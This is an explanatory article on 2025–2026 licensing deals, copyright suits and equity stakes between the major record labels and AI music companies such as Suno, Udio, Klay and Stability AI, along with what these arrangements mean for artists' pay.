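Udio kept its existing product running in the meantime but turned off downloads. Users had 48 hours to retrieve the songs they had already made, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Suno are in a PR battle over ‘walled gardens’*. Udio had become a closed platform, often called a "walled garden", which keeps AI-made music inside it and limits or bars downloads.

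Warner then announced four AI deals in a week. On 19 November it announced its partnership with Stability AI and, an hour later, its settlement with Udio, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*. Music Week's *Warner Music Group signs AI licensing agreement with Udio* reports that the Udio agreement covers recordings and publishing. The next day, Klay announced licences from all three majors. On 25 November Warner settled with Suno.

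Suno agreed to replace its models with licensed ones in 2026 and to restrict downloads. It also bought Songkick, a concert-discovery service, from Warner. Warner Music Group and Suno (2025) did not disclose a settlement sum, but Suno had money available because it had raised $250 million days earlier. Lightspeed, which has also backed Stability AI, invested in that round.

On 21 May 2026 Universal became the first label to license Spotify's planned tool for AI covers and remixes. Merlin, Kobalt and the distributor Believe followed. Sony and Warner were still negotiating in late October, according to Music Business Worldwide. Spotify's co-chief executive Gustav Söderström had said in August that the company could launch without all the major labels, which makes it harder for Sony and Warner to hold out for better terms.

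Suno launched its v6 models on 9 September 2026 with Warner, BMG and Believe. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, said the company had trained them from scratch on licensed data and user data, with nothing from Universal or Sony (Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026)). Suno generates two versions of each song, and it says the user data records which one people prefer. Believe had been blocking the distribution of songs made with Suno as recently as April (Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026)).

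The table shows where each major stood in early December 2026. The Anthropic row refers to the majors' publishing arms.

| AI company | Universal | Sony | Warner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Udio | Settled and licensed | Suing | Settled and licensed |
| Suno | Suing | Suing | Settled and licensed |
| Klay | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed |
| Spotify (covers and remixes tool) | Licensed | Negotiating in October | Negotiating in October |
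| Anthropic | Suing | Suing | Suing |
| Stability AI | Shareholder and partner | Shareholder | Shareholder and partner |

Sony has fought music generators hardest in court, and Warner has been the most willing to settle with them. The two may disagree about their chances of winning. A label that expects to win has a reason to wait, since a ruling against fair use would raise the price of later licences, while one that fears losing would do better to settle before a ruling.

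### Where the Suno and Udio suits stand

No court has decided whether Suno's or Udio's training was fair use, and a decision in the Suno case is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

Universal and Sony's suit against Suno originally listed 560 recordings as examples. After Suno had to give them access to its training data, they identified many more and asked to add 61,026 works. Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused on 18 August 2026 but suggested a separate, related suit. The labels filed one a month later over 60,202 recordings.

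They had also expanded the first case on 25 August, the day Stability AI announced their investment, by claiming that Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. A week later Suno admitted that it had obtained training audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free downloading program. The claim could matter even if Suno wins on fair use, because US law treats breaking certain digital locks as a separate violation from copying. Suno disputes the labels' right to bring the claim and questions whether YouTube's "rolling cipher", a code meant to prevent downloads, is the kind of lock the law protects.

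The labels argue that v6 did not solve the problem because Suno found a roundabout way to train it on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026). Suno might have done this through the preference data, if users were choosing between songs from the older models. But that is a guess, and Suno says it trained v6 on different data from those models.

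On 30 October Suno asked Saylor to pause the second case until he rules on fair use in the first. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) notes that Saylor had already raised the possibility in August. There was no sign of a decision by early December. The deadline for motions that could decide the first case without a trial is 22 June 2027.

Universal and Sony are looking for evidence of market harm. In October they asked a court to make DistroKid, which places musicians' songs on streaming services, reveal how much AI music it handles (Houghton, 2026, *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music*). The labels have already cited a Deezer report that AI tracks made up more than half of Deezer's daily uploads in July. That figure alone does not prove much harm, because many of those tracks may have had hardly any listeners.

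Sony's dispute with Udio has followed a similar course. Sony sued Udio again in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*), after the court refused to let it expand the original case (Law360, *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*). The second suit covers about 30,000 tracks, according to Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again*.

The original Udio case is still at the evidence stage. On 1 December Judge Jeannette Vargas gave Udio until 18 December to produce a sample of its logs, which record users' prompts and the resulting songs. Sony and Udio have hired a neutral statistician to help make the sample representative, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). The logs could help Sony if many users asked for imitations of famous singers, or help Udio if most asked for something new.

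### How much money is at stake?

TheWrap's *Warner Music Group Settles $500 Million Suno Lawsuit, Sets AI Partnership* puts Warner's suit against Suno at $500 million. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 560 listed recordings, which would bring only $84 million even at the maximum of $150,000 each for wilful infringement.

The second suits greatly increase the possible damages. This table shows the number of recordings multiplied by the usual legal minimum of $750 and by the maximum of $150,000.

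| Suit | Recordings | At the minimum | At the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno, first | 560 | $420,000 | $84 million |
| Suno, second | 60,202 | $45 million | $9 billion |
| Udio, second | About 30,000 | $22.5 million | $4.5 billion |

The $9 billion maximum exceeds Suno's $5.4 billion valuation, but a court might count each album as one work. That would make no difference if every recording in the second Suno suit came from a different album. If the recordings made up complete 12-track albums, there would be about 5,000 works and the maximum would be roughly $750 million. This wide range gives both sides good reasons to settle.

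### What other courts have decided

Universal's publishing arm may get a ruling on fair use before its record labels do. In 2023 it and two other publishers sued Anthropic over the lyrics of roughly 500 songs. Judge Eumi Lee heard arguments on fair use on 21 October 2026 but did not rule, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026).

Lee appeared open to Anthropic's defence that day, suggesting that "mash-up" lyrics from an AI model might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the types of output in dispute (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Her comments do not firmly indicate how she will rule.

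In early November, a judge dismissed the same publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs, for which they had been seeking over $3 billion. The judge allowed them to amend the complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Sony's and Warner's publishing arms filed their own suit against Anthropic in August and are seeking up to $150,000 for each composition.

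On 31 July 2026 a Munich court ruled against Suno and for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers. *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) calls the case a landmark. The ruling may matter for Suno's European business, but it is a weak guide to the American cases because German law has no general fair-use exception.

### What do the labels require?

When Warner settled with Suno, Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, said AI had to use licensed models, reflect the value of music "on and off platform" and let artists opt in. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge on UMG’s AI policy*, Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, set similar conditions in a staff memo, including the same demand for responsible training that appears in the Stability AI release.

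The labels apply the licensing requirement mainly to future models. Udio could keep its old product running after it settled, as long as the songs stayed on its platform. Suno kept its earlier models for more than nine months after its deal with Warner. Universal and Warner were therefore willing to work with companies that had trained without permission, once they had settled and promised to change.

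Grainge promised not to license a model that uses an artist's voice, or makes new songs incorporating the artist's existing ones, without the artist's consent. Castle described this in *Sir Lucian Grainge Just Drew the Brightest Line Yet on AI* as a licensing policy that also gives Universal leverage in negotiations. Warner promised that new AI songs would use artists' names, images, voices and compositions only if the artists opt in.

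Both promises mostly concern the music a model produces. As worded, neither requires a label to ask the artist before a developer trains on a recording. The law firm CMS draws a similar distinction in the Suno deal. It says Suno trains future models on licensed Warner content, while users can imitate only the artists who opt in. A singer could therefore refuse to let users imitate her voice and still have her recordings in the training data, unless her contract or the unpublished licence prevents it.

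Spotify's tool gives artists a more practical veto, because each artist decides whether to take part even if the label has signed. This has slowed recruitment. A person who spoke to the Financial Times said today's stars have been harder to persuade than some veteran acts. Veteran acts may have more to gain, since a popular remix could bring new listeners to a song few people still play.

The labels also want payment to grow with use. Brody says Suno shares revenue with rights holders but will not disclose the terms. Axios reported that Kyncl called the deal "deftly negotiated" and the start of a growing source of income for artists and songwriters. Outsiders cannot tell whether the deal is good for artists without knowing the percentage shared and how the money is divided among them.

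Spotify plans to pay royalties from fans' remixes to the artists behind the original songs. Söderström says a remix would increase the original artist's share of the streaming pool, the money that Spotify divides among rights holders.

Suppose the pool is $1 million for 100 million plays, and an artist with 1 million plays earns $10,000. If remixes bring her another 100,000 plays and everyone else's plays stay the same, she earns about $10,989. The extra $989 comes from the other artists in the pool. The tool would increase total payments only if it brought in new money, perhaps from its planned monthly fee.

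Attribution engines are software for tracing an AI song back to the recordings the AI model was trained on. Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, is sceptical of them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio CEO Andrew Sanchez on ‘walled gardens’ in AI music*. If he is right, labels may have to settle for simpler ways of being paid, such as a share of subscription revenue or a fee each time a user remixes a known song.

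### Universal and Warner disagree about downloads

Universal wants AI services to be closed platforms. Michael Nash, its chief digital officer, says they let fans interact with artists' work while keeping derivative content on the service, according to Music In Africa's *AI music firms, major labels clash over ‘Walled Garden’ model*. A fan could turn a ballad into a dance track on Udio, for example, but could not upload the result to Spotify, so the original artist would not have to compete there with thousands of altered versions of the song.

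Warner accepted similar restrictions in its Udio deal but let Suno keep offering downloads. Kyncl's phrase "on and off platform" fits this more flexible policy, because it implies that Warner wants payment for music that leaves the service as well as for music that stays on it.

Suno's limits took effect on 3 September 2026. Free users get seven trial downloads in total, and paying users get 20 or 60 a month, depending on their plan. Premier subscribers who use Studio, Suno's editing software, have no cap (zinstrel, in *What If We're Wrong About Suno?*). Suno says it intends the limits, along with watermarking and fingerprinting, to prevent spam and mass exports.

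The limits would stop one subscriber from exporting thousands of songs, but if each of Suno's roughly 2 million paying users downloaded 20 songs a month, they would still export 40 million tracks a month. Universal can reasonably argue that the limits do not solve its problem. Warner can answer that most users will never reach their full allowance, and that earning money from a popular service is better than spending years trying to stop it.

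Universal seems to object to downloads on principle. Grainge has warned against business models that "fail to respect artists' work" and encourage low-quality AI content. But a closed platform also suits Universal commercially because it protects streaming royalties, and record companies have always controlled distribution as part of their business.

### The AI companies' case

Suno argues that it used recordings to teach its models statistical patterns, and that copying them for this purpose is fair use. The strongest version of the argument treats the training separately from the songs the models produce. American copyright in a sound recording covers only the actual recorded sounds, so another musician may record a close imitation without infringing it, though using the underlying composition still requires permission. Suno can therefore argue that its models learn a style from many songs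 and make new recordings, as session musicians have always done, but on a large scale.

The labels argue that Suno had to copy whole recordings to train its model and that its output competes with those recordings. They rely on market dilution, the idea that large numbers of AI songs can reduce the value of human recordings even if no song copies another. A session musician might make a few hundred tracks a year, while a music generator can make millions. The argument is strongest for background music, where listeners may not care who made it. It is weaker for stars, because few of a singer's fans would accept an anonymous AI track as a substitute.

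In PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno also pleads copyright misuse. That defence can stop copyright owners from enforcing their rights while they are using them to gain more control than the law grants. In the first case, Suno had already accused the labels of anticompetitive conduct that extends "an unlawful monopoly" over music.

The accusation makes some economic sense. The three majors own so many well-known recordings that a start-up would struggle to build a mainstream remix service without licensing them, so the majors could set terms that protect their existing business from competition. But copyright normally lets an owner refuse a licence. Warner also gave Suno a licence that allows downloads while Universal and Sony kept suing it, which makes it harder to argue that the three are acting together.

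Paul Sinclair, Suno's chief music officer and a former executive at Warner's Atlantic label, argues against closed platforms more generally. In February 2026 he called for "open studios" and said closed systems would have prevented streaming as people know it. Complete Music Update's *Suno is a feral pig rampaging through a well tended garden* reports his argument and the angry reply from organisations representing creators, which accused Suno of plundering creative work and undermining the market artists depend on.

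Streaming is an odd example for Sinclair to choose. Spotify's subscribers can listen offline but can't take the files to another service, and this restriction helped persuade the labels to license it. His argument applies better to musicians than to listeners. A musician needs to put a song in a video, edit it in other software or release it under her own name. If everything she makes stays on one platform, she has to leave her work behind to move to a better competitor.

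Closed platforms are therefore easier to justify for remixes than for original songs. Fans already needed permission to publish remixes, so a ban on downloads takes little away from them. But a user who writes her own lyrics and melody may owe the label nothing for that song, so the ban mainly protects the label from competition.

Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, says the company always believed it had to work with the music industry. He told WBUR (2026) that music is too important culturally for AI songs to stay in a world of their own. The labels have good reason to doubt that Suno always held this view, since it trained on their recordings before negotiating with them. But training first also gave Suno a popular product, which made it a more valuable partner for Warner.

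### Where does Stability AI fit?

Stability AI meets the labels' main condition more easily than Suno or Udio did, because it had licences for its music training data before it approached the labels. Its models make instrumental music and sound effects, so users cannot ask for a famous singer's voice. It also aims its new tools at professionals, who might use a generated drum part in a larger recording, whereas Suno became popular by giving ordinary users complete songs.

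Stability AI is more open than Suno on downloads, though. The licence for its free models lets users sell what they make. Once someone has a copy of a model, Stability AI cannot limit how many tracks they make or keep those tracks off streaming services. Universal is both a shareholder and a partner, even though this is almost the opposite of a closed platform.

Billboard's *UMG's Chief Digital Officer Talks Udio Deal, Suno Lawsuit* lists Stability AI among Universal's partners and describes closed platforms as one of Universal's most important interests. It reports that Universal wants to work with as many AI music companies as possible, provided it gets what Nash calls a "seat at the table". This may partly explain why Universal backs Stability AI, since it could prefer some influence over a company with open models to none.

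Nash's reason for closed platforms better reconciles the two positions. He wants to keep altered versions of artists' work from leaving a service. Stable Audio was not trained on Universal's catalogue, so an ordinary track from it is not a version of a Universal song. Professionals also need to export their work, as when a film composer adds a string part to a film. Suno seems to follow the same logic in lifting its download limits for Premier subscribers who use Studio.

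This explanation covers remixes but not market dilution. A user can make hundreds of instrumental tracks with Stable Audio and upload them to streaming services, where they compete with human recordings for the same royalties. Licensing the training data doesn't prevent this. Stable Audio is probably a much smaller threat than Suno because it can't generate vocals and has a much smaller audience, but it poses the same kind of threat. If Universal objects to any large supply of AI music on streaming services, its partnership with Stability AI is hard to reconcile with that objection.

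Open models also create a risk that Udio's closed service avoids. Someone could collect a singer's recordings without permission and fine-tune Stable Audio on them at home. The model might then closely imitate her band's style, and Stability AI and the label might not know. If the label found out, it could sue the person, but it could not switch the model off.

Sony and Warner have less difficulty here than Universal. Warner already accepts downloads from Suno, and Sony's suits against Suno and Udio concern unlicensed copying, which Stability AI avoided when it built Stable Audio. All three labels would face a harder test if Stability AI trained a model on their catalogues. Universal could insist on the closed approach it took with Udio, while Warner could allow limited downloads as it did with Suno. Stability AI might have to offer each label a different version of the same product.

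## What do shares give the labels that a licence does not, and do artists benefit?

Shares let the labels profit if Stability AI becomes more valuable, even if it never uses their music. Shares may also give the labels inside information about the company and some influence over it. Artists will benefit only if the labels choose or are obliged to pass on part of any gain, and none of the three labels is known to have promised to share gains from Stability AI.

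### How the two pay

A licence can bring in money from the first year, whether or not the AI company makes a profit. It also lets the label set conditions, such as a ban on imitating singers' voices, and sue if the company breaks them. Music Business Worldwide reported after an earnings call that Warner expects its licence with Suno to become a "material" source of revenue. In his September staff note, Robert Kyncl said Warner's artists and songwriters would for the first time earn money from people making music as well as listening to it, according to Axios.

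Shares in a start-up usually pay nothing for years. The owner makes money by selling them at a higher price, typically when a larger company buys the start-up or when it lists on a stock exchange. RouteNote, a music distributor, points out that shares let the labels gain from Stability AI's growth in a way that licence fees alone would not.

Suppose a label can take either $1 million a year in licence fees for five years or $5 million of shares. If the company collapses after five years, the licence will have earned the label $5 million and the shares will be worthless. If the company instead becomes ten times as valuable, the licence still earns $5 million, while the shares are worth about $50 million, less any dilution from later funding rounds.

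### Information, influence and a hedge

An investor with access to a company's accounts can see which products sell and what they cost to run. That would help a label negotiate with other AI companies by showing roughly what they could afford to pay. The labels' rights to such information from Stability AI are undisclosed.

Lofai Lo of Warner has argued that labels should get involved early, because if they are "part of the discussions" they can help shape how the industry handles AI and protect artists' economic rights (Ang). He was talking about AI in general, and labels can join those discussions without owning shares. Universal and Warner were developing tools with Stability AI months before the round. Shares would matter more if Stability AI changed direction or found a buyer, since a partner without shares might have no say in either. Sony's shares are its only publicly known connection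 to the company.

The shares could also work as a hedge. If AI music reduced the labels' income from recordings, a rise in the shares' value might make up some of the loss.

The shares would be a very small hedge against lost revenue. Universal had revenue of €2.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Universal Music Group (2026), and €3.29 billion in the second, or about €12.4 billion a year at that rate. Losing 1% of that would cost it about $144 million a year. If Universal had invested a hypothetical $10 million in Stability AI, those shares would have to rise to more than 15 times their original value to cover one year's loss.

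The shares might not rise when AI music takes listeners from human singers. Suno is more likely than Stability AI to take those listeners, and its success could make Stability AI's shares less valuable. Buying a small stake in every large AI music company would be a better hedge, but Universal and Sony are suing Suno, the largest one.

Universal's executives also play down the threat when they speak to investors. Michael Nash said that Universal had its highest share of the recorded-music market since 2013 while AI uploads were climbing to tens of thousands of tracks a day. Ingham's *On… Universal, Spotify, Virgin, and the ‘leakage’ causing analyst discomfort* reports that he called this "empirical disproof" of the idea that AI music explained a dip in Universal's market share. Universal could keep its share of a shrinking market, so the figure does not rule out harm. Still, the remark is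 awkward for a company whose lawyers argue that AI music damages the market for human recordings.

### Could a label take shares in place of fees?

Artists' contracts commonly entitle them to part of the income from licensing their recordings, but may not cover profits on shares the label owns. A label could therefore keep more money by accepting a lower licence fee and taking shares to make up the difference.

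Suppose an AI company offers a label $10 million for a licence, and the label's contracts give artists 25% of licence income. The artists would get $2.5 million. If the label instead took $6 million in cash and $4 million in shares, the artists would get $1.5 million, losing $1 million without being asked. If the shares later rose to $20 million, the label could keep all of that unless its contracts or policy required it to share.

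The label takes a risk in this example too, because the shares could become worthless. A start-up with little money might also have been unable to pay it $10 million in cash. But the artists bear part of the risk through their lower fees, so they have a good claim to part of the gain.

None of the majors is known to have licensed its catalogue to Stability AI, so there is no sign that any of them has undercharged the company for a licence. A small existing stake would give a label little reason to undercharge for a future one. If a label with 2% of the shares gave up $1 million in fees, its share of the company's profits would rise by only about $20,000. The danger would come from a licence paid for with additional shares.

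### What happened to the Spotify shares

The majors got shares in Spotify while licensing their catalogues to it. Some of those shares were later worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the labels had to decide what to give their artists. The table uses figures from Music Business Worldwide's *Universal has sold a chunk of Spotify stock for around $467M* (2026).

| Label | What it sold | Proceeds before tax | Artists' part | Paid to artists still in debt to the label? |
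|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony, 2018 | Half of its 5.7% stake | $768 million | Unclear | Yes |
| Warner, 2018 | Its whole stake | $504 million | 25%, or $126 million | No, credited against the debt |
| Universal, first half of 2026 | Just under a third of a planned sale of half its stake | $467 million | About $131 million (estimate) | Yes, under its policy |

The last column matters to artists who have not yet recouped their advances. Suppose an artist owed $200,000 and her share of the proceeds was $20,000. Under Warner's approach, she would owe $180,000 and receive no cash. Under Sony's, she would receive $20,000 and still owe $200,000. Warner's method helps an artist whose later royalties are large enough to clear the debt, but many artists never earn that much.

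Sony paid its artists and affiliated independent labels even where their contracts gave them no right to a share, according to HITS Daily Double, a music trade publication. Half of the formula depended on how much each act had contributed to Sony's Spotify revenue over ten years. The report, which rounds the whole sum to $750 million, doesn't make clear whether Sony shared out all of it or only the part set aside for artists and labels.

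Universal's policy came from Taylor Swift. When she signed with the company in November 2018, she asked it to give artists money from any sale of its Spotify shares, without deducting what they owed. She said this condition mattered more to her than any other in the deal. She was therefore able to win a concession for thousands of artists who lacked her bargaining power.

Universal announced in April 2026 that it would sell half of its Spotify stake. "Artists will share in the proceeds," it said in the release, as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Universal is selling 50% of its Spotify stake, generating around $1.4 billion* (2026). Universal did not say what percentage artists would receive, and its chief financial officer, Matt Ellis, said only that payments would be "consistent with our royalty policies".

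The 28% estimate comes from Bill Ackman, an investor who was trying to take over Universal at the time. In a letter to its board, he calculated that selling the whole stake would raise about $3.1 billion, of which artists would receive around $866 million. Ingham applied the same proportions to the half that Universal planned to sell, then worth $1.45 billion, and got roughly $405 million for artists, $240 million in tax and $805 million for Universal. Ackman's fund was a Universal shareholder and may have had good information, but Universal has not confirmed the figure.

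Universal is using its own part of the proceeds to buy back its shares, which mainly benefits its shareholders. Those shareholders also have reason to dislike payments to artists. On the April earnings call, an analyst at BofA Securities asked how much "leakage" there would be from tax and payments to artists. Ingham mocked the word because artists' music had helped make Spotify valuable.

Artists have no say in when a label sells its shares. Sony sold Spotify shares in 2018 at a price that valued the company at about $27 billion. By August 2026, Spotify's market value was $98.3 billion. Universal's artists gained because it waited to sell, though they would have lost if Spotify's share price had fallen.

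Stability AI would have to do extremely well to produce sums like these. If the three majors invested a hypothetical $30 million at Forge's valuation, the company would have to be worth about $7.7 billion for their combined shares to match what Universal alone raised from Spotify in six months. That is well above Suno's latest valuation, and Stability AI would have to be worth even more if it sold more shares to other investors in the meantime.

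### Bertelsmann and Napster

An earlier investment in a music start-up led to lawsuits against the investor. In October 2000 the German media group Bertelsmann agreed to lend Napster $50 million to turn its free file-sharing network into a paid, legal service. The deal also gave Bertelsmann the right to take a stake in Napster. Bertelsmann's record company, BMG, was one of the labels suing Napster, and it promised to drop its claims once the new service was running.

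The legal service never replaced the old one. Napster closed its network in July 2001 and filed for bankruptcy the next year, by which time Bertelsmann had lent it more than $80 million. In 2003 songwriters and music publishers sued Bertelsmann, and Universal and the record company EMI then sued it too. They argued that Bertelsmann's money had kept Napster running for months while users went on copying songs, and that Bertelsmann had enough control over Napster to share responsibility.

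Bertelsmann denied liability but settled, paying Universal $60 million in 2006 and agreeing in 2007 to pay Warner $110 million and a group of music publishers $130 million. The three settlements totalled $300 million, more than three times the loans.

Limited liability protects shareholders from the company's debts, but not from claims over their own conduct. US copyright law lets a copyright owner sue anyone, including an investor, who knowingly helps another party infringe, or who profits from infringement and has the power to stop it.

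The majors run much less of that risk with Stability AI. When Bertelsmann made its loan, a court had already ordered Napster to stop the copying of protected songs, although the order was on hold during an appeal, and Bertelsmann was deeply involved in planning the new service. The labels are minority shareholders with no announced board seat, and Stability AI trained the disputed versions of Stable Diffusion years before the labels invested. Getty would struggle to show that Universal helped to copy its photographs. But the Napster case does show that an investor that gains more control over a company may find it harder to deny responsibility for what the company does.

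Universal once sued Bertelsmann for financing Napster, and it now owns shares in Stability AI alongside Napster's co-founder, Sean Parker. Sony, through a merger and later buyout, owns the record company that Bertelsmann had at the time.

### Would artists share in a gain on Stability AI?

Universal's promise covers Spotify. In the April release, the company described it as consistent with its "approach to artist compensation", which suggests a broader principle, but did not mention AI companies. Sony's 2018 payments also concerned Spotify. Warner has told artists that they will share in revenue from Suno, which is licence income rather than a gain on shares. Artists can reasonably expect all three labels to follow their Spotify policies, but cannot yet hold them to it.

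The labels could also argue for treating these shares differently from their Spotify shares. They got the Spotify shares alongside licences for the catalogue, so artists could say that their recordings had helped pay for the stake. Artists would have a weaker claim if the labels bought the Stability AI shares entirely with their own cash and licensed no recordings. Labels don't ask artists to cover the loss when an ordinary investment fails, so they could argue that they should keep the gains when one succeeds.

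Artists can reply that the labels had more to offer than cash. Prem Akkaraju said his investors brought a "direct connection to artists". The artists contributed something of value if that connection helped the labels get into the round or get a better price, especially if well-known musicians tested or promoted Stability AI's tools without separate payment.

Even a label that wanted to share the money with artists would have to decide whether to divide the full sale price or only the profit. If the hypothetical $30 million of shares sold for $90 million, artists would get $25.2 million from 28% of the sale price, but $16.8 million from 28% of the $60 million profit. The distinction hardly mattered with Spotify because the labels had paid so little for their shares.

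Dividing the money among artists would be harder too. A label can look up how often each of its artists was played on Spotify, but Stable Audio was not trained on the majors' recordings, so there is no comparable record of what each artist contributed. A label could divide the money in proportion to total streaming revenue, which would favour its biggest stars, or equally, which might produce very small payments. Split equally among 100,000 artists, $16.8 million would be $168 each.

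### What artists' groups want

In June 2026, two months before the round, organisations representing artists, songwriters and their managers wrote an open letter about the labels' AI deals. It had 31 signatories, including Britain's Ivors Academy, which represents songwriters and composers, according to Complete Music Update's *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (2026). Most of the letter's complaints would apply to a deal that combined shares with a licence, although it does not mention Stability AI or shareholdings.

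In *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals*, a letter organised by the European Music Managers Alliance (EMMA), the groups say labels and publishers have been telling artists they will be opted in to AI uses by default, and have made AI clauses a standard condition of new contracts. They want artists to be able to refuse without a penalty, and to know what percentage goes to the creator, the label and the AI company. They also say labels must not treat the value created by artists' work as a general asset of their own.

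Artists' groups want commitments on AI while the deals are still new, partly because of what happened with streaming. In the late 2000s the majors and Spotify worked out a payment system for streaming without consulting artists, and many creators blame it for their low incomes today. Once such a system is in place, everyone who benefits from it has a reason to resist changing it.

Annabella Coldrick, who runs the Music Managers Forum in Britain, said managers had supported the labels' demand that AI companies ask permission first, and now wanted "the same courtesy" from the labels. Her point is strong because the labels argue against Suno that anyone who profits from creative work should get consent first. A label may have a contractual right to license a recording without asking the singer, but Suno also claims a legal right to train without asking the label.

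Shares leave artists with even less information than licences do. An artist who suspects she has been underpaid under a licence can sometimes audit the royalties. She would find it much harder to find out that the label had accepted a lower fee in return for shares, or to work out what those shares were worth. No artists' organisation has a seat on Stability AI's board, and neither Stability AI nor the labels have announced any arrangement for artists to own part of the company.

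Making Scene's *The Labels Aren’t Fighting AI. They’re Buying Into It*, an opinion piece for independent musicians, directs this criticism at the round. It compares the labels to flour suppliers that have started to buy the bakery, while artists still think only about the price of flour. It accepts that not every musician in a training set deserves shares, but argues that artists should negotiate for continuing payments, limits on future uses and reports on how AI companies use their work.

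That argument applies better to AudioSparx's musicians than to the majors' artists. Recordings from AudioSparx make up most of Stable Audio's training set, and the library offers its musicians a share of revenue from AI licensing. If Stable Audio increases Stability AI's value tenfold, the three labels will gain through their shares even though Stable Audio was not trained on their recordings, while the AudioSparx musicians will gain only if their licence payments rise too.

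### The labels' reply

The IFPI, the record companies' international trade body, answered the open letter by citing what labels do for artists outside their own contracts. It said labels have sued infringers, pushed for new laws and developed licences to make sure artists and songwriters get paid. It urged the music business to stay united against irresponsible AI companies. Warner said that month that it was setting up "guardrails" and building a healthy AI market on behalf of artists everywhere, according to Music Week.

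There is a lot of truth in this. Few musicians could afford to sue Suno over tens of thousands of recordings, and a successful suit by the labels would make it easier for everyone else to demand payment. But Complete Music Update pointed out that the IFPI did not answer the question about how labels and artists would divide the money. Even if a label gets a lot of money from an AI company, it may give its artists too little of it.

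The labels could make a better argument for their investment in Stability AI: they risked their own money, artists lose nothing if it fails, and the company builds its music tools with licensed material. If the tools are good, musicians who receive nothing from the shares could still save time in the studio. To satisfy critics, the labels would also have to show that they had not given up licence income in exchange for the shares. They could do so by publishing what they paid and what, if anything, they promised in return.

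### Three competitors, one supplier

The majors compete with one another for artists and listeners, so owning parts of the same AI company raises competition questions. Each could learn what the others were developing if Stability AI passed on details. The majors might also press Stability AI to give independent labels worse tools or charge them higher prices, or they might refuse to license their music to its competitors.

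Refusing to license Stability AI's rivals would make little commercial sense for the labels at the likely size of their stakes. If a label owned 2% of Stability AI and Suno offered it $20 million for a licence, refusing would pay only if it raised Stability AI's value by at least $1 billion. Warner has already licensed Suno while keeping its partnership with Stability AI, and the three majors disagree about who else should get a licence.

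Independent labels have an unusual protection against the majors' influence over Stability AI, because most can download the free Stable Audio models and keep using them. This protection would be weaker if Stability AI offered its best new features only in paid online products, particularly if the majors' agreements gave the majors early or exclusive access.

Sharing confidential information is the more realistic concern. Each label could reduce the risk by separating the staff who work with Stability AI from those who negotiate with artists and streaming services, and Stability AI could refuse to discuss one label's projects with another. Neither measure would require the labels to sell their shares, but the companies have not said whether they have such rules.

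The European Commission raised a similar concern in November 2025, when it objected to Universal's planned purchase of Downtown. One of Downtown's businesses handled royalty data for rival labels, which Universal might have been able to see. Universal completed the purchase in February 2026. It bought all of Downtown but has only a minority stake in Stability AI.

At $76 million, the whole funding round is also probably too small to trigger an automatic review in the United States. Buyers there generally have to notify the authorities of a share purchase only if it exceeds a threshold, which was $126.4 million in 2025. The authorities can still investigate a smaller purchase if they think it harms competition.

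### Was Stability AI the first?

Paine writes that Stability AI was the first AI company to sell shares directly to all three majors in one round. This is plausible, because no earlier example is publicly known. A private company could have sold them shares without announcing it, but a start-up would have good reason to publicise having all three as investors.

Klay is the closest comparison. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* reports that Klay's licences with all three majors were described as the first of their kind, but the announcement included no purchase of shares. The majors had previously owned parts of Spotify, though it is not primarily an AI company.

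The labels had wanted shares in music generators before they invested in Stability AI. In June 2025 they were reportedly asking Suno and Udio for small stakes as well as licence fees, according to Dynamoi's *Major Labels Race To Strike AI Music Deals With Suno, Udio* (2025). AI Law Wiki's *Major Labels Settle Suno Udio 2026* says Universal's later talks with Suno stalled partly over reported demands for shares, but its sourcing is thin. If the reports are right, the labels wanted shares in companies across the industry, and Stability AI may simply have been the first to agree to sell them to all three.

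Some blogs say Warner received shares in Suno when the two companies settled. This is possible, but there is no good evidence for it, and the companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to eWeek's *Warner Music Ends Legal Battle With AI Firm Suno*. A stake in Suno would probably be worth far more than the same percentage of Stability AI.

The majors have also made other AI investments separately. In March 2025, Sony Music invested in Vermillio, which helps artists control AI uses of their voice and likeness. Warner bought all of Sureel, which makes software for tracing how AI models use music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI, the attribution startup*. That gives Warner far more power over Sureel than any of the majors is likely to have over Stability AI. STIM, which collects royalties for Swedish songwriters, had already named Sureel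 the preferred provider for its own AI licence. If such software helps decide who gets paid, rival labels and independent songwriters will want proof that Warner cannot skew the results in its favour.
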